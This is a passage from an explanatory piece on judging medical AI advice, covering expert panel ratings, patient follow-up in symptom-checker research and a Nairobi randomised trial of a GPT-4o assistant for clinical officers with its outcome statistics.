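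The change in ratings shows how far the arguments moved panellists, but not whether they should have moved. To test that, organisers could include scenarios that a good trial has already settled, and give some panellists a sound argument and others a persuasive but flawed one. If the sound arguments change 60% of wrong ratings and the flawed ones change 10% of right ratings, the panellists are mostly correcting mistakes. If the figures are 60% and 55%, they are mostly yielding to persuasion, whether or not the argument is sound. No study described here has run this test on an appropriateness panel.

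### What happened to the patients

Outcomes can sometimes expose a mistake that a model and a panel share. *Symptom checkers*, a critique of research on apps that advise people whether to seek care, suggests following patients and then asking a panel what should have been done. This works well for facts that were already true when the advice was given, such as a serious left main narrowing that a later scan reveals. It works less well for judgments, because a panel that knows the man with angina had a heart attack may judge the advice to wait too harshly. None of the studies that the critique surveyed had examined everyone who was told their problem was not urgent, or even a random sample of them, so urgent cases that were wrongly dismissed could easily have gone unnoticed.

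A randomised trial does not require judging cases one at a time. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma. The assistant read the record as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
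|---|---|---|---|
| Better expert rating of the treatment plan (2,000 visits reviewed) | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

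*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same network, relied on expert ratings of errors. Its main results were 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. The trial did not find the visible benefit to patients that someone might have expected from those figures alone.

The trial does not show that the experts' ratings were wrong. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, and better plans could easily have a smaller effect, since most people at a primary care clinic recover anyway. Suppose the AI replaces a bad plan with a good one for one patient in ten, and a bad plan doubles the risk of failure from 2% to 4%. The overall rate would fall from 2.2% to 2.0%. Detecting that would take about 80,000 patients in each group, and more after accounting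 for each clinician treating many patients.

The ratings may also have improved more than the care did, because the experts judged the recorded plan and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. The researchers checked prescriptions directly for patients with a fever and found no improvement in the correct use of antibiotics, though this group was small. The trial also did not test what would have happened if clinicians had followed all the advice.

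The outcome also depended partly on expert opinion. Six family doctors made up the panel for both results. Two of them reviewed each possible treatment failure and decided whether it counted, without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

So the trial is a reason not to treat a better rating as proof of a better outcome, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular rating was correct. The visits with rated plans don't provide enough evidence either, because 2,000 visits would include only about 40 treatment failures. Advice about stable angina might be easier to test. Every patient can complete an angina questionnaire after a year, so a trial would not have to rely on rare treatment failures.
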